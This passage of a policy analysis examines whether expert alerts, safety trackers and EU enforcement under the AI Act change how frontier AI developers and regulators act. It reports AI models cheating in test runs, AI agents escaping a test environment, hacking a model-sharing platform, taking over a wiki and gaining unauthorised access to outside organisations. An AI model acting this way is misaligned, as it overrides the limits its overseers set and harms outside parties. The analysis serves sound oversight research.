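Disclosure is the best-documented response to public criticism, partly because it is the easiest to see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but a company that trains its next model more cautiously after a bad review may never mention it. The record could therefore understate how much criticism changes development. However, companies like to publicise their safety work, so large changes would probably not stay hidden for long.

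Tests of the models themselves could reveal some of these changes. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how AI models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between companies and says openly available models did worst. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

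The tracker is too new to have had a measurable effect. If xAI's next model cheats in only 20% of runs, the company may have responded to the bad publicity, or its models may have been improving anyway. Gray Swan could check by running the same tests on older models, which would show the trend before the tracker launched. It would also need to keep some test scenarios secret, since a company could train a model to behave well in the published ones without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

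## What expert alerts could achieve with AI regulators and developers

The ESRB's AI warning of 25 June 2026 is about cyberattacks. According to the ESRB, frontier AI models can write working attacks on software flaws in minutes or hours, a job that used to take human experts days or weeks. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, but this delay offers little protection if an attacker's AI model finds the same flaw within that time.

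Banks also have to test each fix before installing it, in case it breaks something else. Suppose a bank can test 20 critical fixes a month and starts receiving 60. After three months it has a backlog of 120, and it must either leave those flaws unfixed or install untested fixes and risk an outage. Banks share software and suppliers, so many could face this choice at once.

The ESRB addressed the warning to all EU institutions and member states. It mentions AI developers only as one of several groups that need to coordinate, and it doesn't ask them to delay or restrict a model. Because leading developers are concentrated outside the EU, the ESRB called for measures to give Europe adequate access to new models. A developer that did everything the ESRB wanted would probably share its models with more organisations.

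### What followed the AI warning

Much of the official response began before the warning came out. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in May, Frank Elderson of the ECB told banks to prepare even if they had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for stronger defences, as Katanich (2026) reported in *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*. The warning already cites this request, so can't have prompted it. The ECB's president also chairs the ESRB, as Linklaters noted in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*.

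The ECB's request changed what banks and supervisors did. Supervisors are to discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow, presumably to give banks time for the plans. But the request came from a supervisor with binding powers over the banks, so it is weak evidence of what the ESRB's warning could have achieved alone.

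The European Commission published its own plan later on 7 July. It intends to set up an EU-wide capacity to evaluate frontier models in 2027, according to MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators*. The Commission could not have written the plan in a day, but it has a seat on the ESRB and so may have known what the warning would contain.

The most plausible effect of the warning is a joint statement that the European supervisory authorities issued on 31 July, urging financial firms to look for software flaws continuously instead of periodically. The authorities had also begun asking critical technology suppliers how they manage AI risks, and used the answers to set their 2027 inspection priorities, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

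A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the statement builds on the Commission's plan and the ECB's letter as well as the ESRB's warning. The authorities had been raising awareness of these risks since the first frontier models came out, according to the ESAs' (2026) press release welcoming the warning. They would probably have issued some guidance anyway, but the warning may have made it earlier or more urgent.

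It is too early to say whether banks are safer. In November the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*), but much of that review probably covered the months before banks drew up their plans. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The ECB was still assessing the banks' plans on 7 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks*).

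No AI company appears to have changed anything because of the warning. CPO Magazine reported that the Commission and European finance ministers had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos without success, while OpenAI had offered a comparable model, GPT-5.5, to dozens of organisations in the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5.5's successor two days after the ESRB published its warning, so it probably made the offer before the warning.

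### The qualified alert

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives experts a more direct route to a regulator. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". In the Act, this term means large-scale harm from the most capable models, not risk spreading through the financial system. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models with similar capabilities or impact, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). After an alert, the Commission can demand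 information from the developer, evaluate the model, or request measures to reduce the risk.

A majority of the panel (at least 31 of its 60 members) must support an alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. This is very fast by the standards of housing policy, but the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first.

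The AI Office can also close an alert without acting on it. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for doing so, although it must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for information from a company. An ESRB recommendation is stronger in this respect because its addressee must act or explain why it hasn't.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's discussions on 23 November, mentions none. However, the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the panel could have issued one privately. A private alert could inform the AI Office, but it could not embarrass a developer or give outsiders a reason to press for action.

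Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts for the year before it gained its full powers. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the panel existed for only the last two months before it gained those powers.

The panel is more independent than the ESRB in one way. Its members can't work for an AI developer, whereas the central bank governors on the ESRB's board vote on warnings about their own countries. But the Commission appoints the panel's experts for renewable two-year terms and helps run their secretariat, so the experts may find it easier to criticise a developer than to criticise the AI Office for ignoring an alert.

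### The first use of the EU's powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

It first used these powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The demand came soon after serious incidents at several AI companies. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

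On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

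Between these steps, on 21 September, the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It concluded that the Hugging Face incident had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This assessment may have strengthened the case for the October requests, but the Commission had already begun asking questions in August, and the incidents alone were reason enough to continue.

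The EU's own panel had a clearer influence. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every containment breach by a model, any effect on the EU, and the changes the companies had made as a result. The experts shaped this investigation without issuing an alert, though they did not start it.

The Commission's powers may be weaker than they look. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says one question is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A developer that expects to win this argument in court has less reason to give in to the Commission.

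But legal uncertainty can also make a company more forthcoming. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although the event did not obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) pointed to a clause in the EU's code of practice under which filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just said it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

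Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be, so regulators can't count on being told about them. Reporting an incident to the Commission also doesn't make it public. When Hennis wrote, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had revealed when OpenAI filed its report on the wiki.

### Finance and AI compared

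| Condition | Housing risk in the EU | Frontier AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible authority | National regulators, sometimes with ministers | The AI Office for models, financial supervisors for banks' defences |
| Backstop power | The ECB can raise capital buffers but can't cap mortgages | Fines, restrictions and recalls, apparently not yet used |
| Agreed indicators | Credit growth, house prices, loan-to-value ratios | Training compute, with few agreed tests of dangerous abilities |
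| Third parties that impose costs | Nobody reliably | Possibly business customers and investors |
| Speed of change | Years | Months |
| Scope for activity to move | To lenders outside the rules | To other developers and countries |

The AI Office may be more receptive to an alert than regulators are to a housing warning. Regulators have reason to deny the ESRB's claim that their own policies are inadequate, but the AI Office can agree that a company's model is dangerous without admitting a mistake. Inaction bias could still make the office hesitate, since users would notice at once if it blocked a popular model.

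The AI Office's powers also need time to become credible, as US banks' slow response to the leveraged lending guidance suggests. The Office has had them for only four months. Its information requests are useful partly because they show developers that it will follow up.

A shortage of agreed tests could weaken alerts. In November the AI Office was still asking experts how to evaluate the most capable models, according to the European Commission's workshop invitation, *Call for participants*. Training compute is easier to define but only a rough guide to what a model can do. If the panel and a developer disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the AI Office may struggle to tell who is right.

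Finance has better indicators than AI, but they have resolved few policy questions. European regulators, for example, did not follow the official formula for the countercyclical buffer. AI also has an advantage, because researchers can run the same test on a model many times and compare the results with those of earlier models. An alert that came with a test the AI Office could repeat would be harder to dismiss than a forecast about house prices, since nobody can rerun a housing boom.

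Business customers could make an alert costly for a developer, as foreign banks make it costly for a country to be on FATF's grey list. More than 90% of ECB-supervised banks use AI, according to EconoTimes, and the ECB has told banks to seek assurances from their technology suppliers. If it told them to seek similar assurances about a model named in an alert, the developer could lose contracts. But only a few companies make frontier models, so banks have few alternatives. Banks also want to use the most capable models to find flaws in their own software, which gives them a reason to oppose restrictions.

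AI changes too quickly for the slow responses common in housing policy. Croatia adopted mortgage limits 43 months after its warning. A developer that released a new model every four months would release ten in that time. The ESRB moved faster on AI, publishing its warning 12 days after adopting it, compared with at least 67 days for its housing warnings. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), it also commits to reassessing the risk every quarter.

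Fast change in AI could also help experts build a reputation, which Ferran and Alexander considered essential for a body without binding powers. A housing warning may take years to prove right or wrong, but the incidents of summer 2026 quickly supported the ESRB's claim that AI models can carry out attacks on their own. However, the ESRB was mainly worried about criminals using the models.

AI activity can move elsewhere, as leveraged lending did when it left US banks. A developer could withhold a model from the EU and release it elsewhere, but this would do little to protect European banks because attackers can use the model from anywhere. The ESRB also expects attackers to obtain comparable models eventually through leaks, theft, independent development or open release. If one developer delays a model by three months but a rival releases a similar one after a month, the delay protects banks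 for at most a month.

However, there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could make the same request of all of them at once, as the ECB did in 2020 when it asked banks not to pay dividends. Anthropic and OpenAI want any pause to cover their rivals too. An alert might help a regulator arrange such a pause, but only if it concerns a danger common to several models.

### What an alert could change

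The judgements in this table are inferences from the evidence on finance, public naming in other fields and AI companies' conduct so far. No study appears to have measured the effect of an expert alert on an AI regulator or developer. A backstop power counts here only if the developer believes the authority would use it.

| Outcome | Without a backstop power | With a backstop power |
|---|---|---|
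| The regulator pays attention | Likely, especially if it is already worried | Likely, and more useful because it can investigate |
| The developer discloses more | Plausible if disclosure is cheap | Likely, but mainly to the regulator |
| The developer delays or alters a release | Unlikely, unless it already has doubts or its rivals do the same | Plausible, if the authority acts in time |

Regulators' attention is the easiest outcome for an alert to achieve, but it may also be where an alert adds least. The European supervisory authorities cited the ESRB's warning within a month, and the AI Office used its panel's questions, but both were already working on the problem. Similarly, 44% of the countries that received housing warnings responded adequately, but some would have done so anyway. An alert should add most when the panel knows something the AI Office doesn't, for example that a model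 below the compute threshold has dangerous abilities.

A backstop power affects both how much a company discloses and who sees it. Public criticism has probably led companies to publish a few documents, such as Anthropic's partial whistleblowing policy. The AI Office can use binding powers to ask for information that a company would never volunteer, but it may have to keep the answers confidential. The public could then learn less from a successful alert than from a company's response to a critical scorecard.

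Delaying a release is much harder without a backstop power. Public criticism did not stop companies from weakening their pledges to pause, but OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview when US officials asked. That request does not appear to have followed a public expert alert, so it is evidence of governments' power, and the effect of an alert remains untested.

In the EU, an alert could delay a model's release only if the experts learned about the model before the public did. Otherwise, the Commission would have to restrict or withdraw a product that people already use. That is a more visible step than asking a developer to wait, and officials would probably want stronger evidence for it. The panel would have a better chance of changing a release if the AI Office gave it test results beforehand.

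An alert could also help officials who want to restrict a model but fear the reaction, since they could defend the restriction by citing a majority of the EU's own expert panel. It would have much less effect on officials who don't want to act, because they can close the alert without giving a reason.
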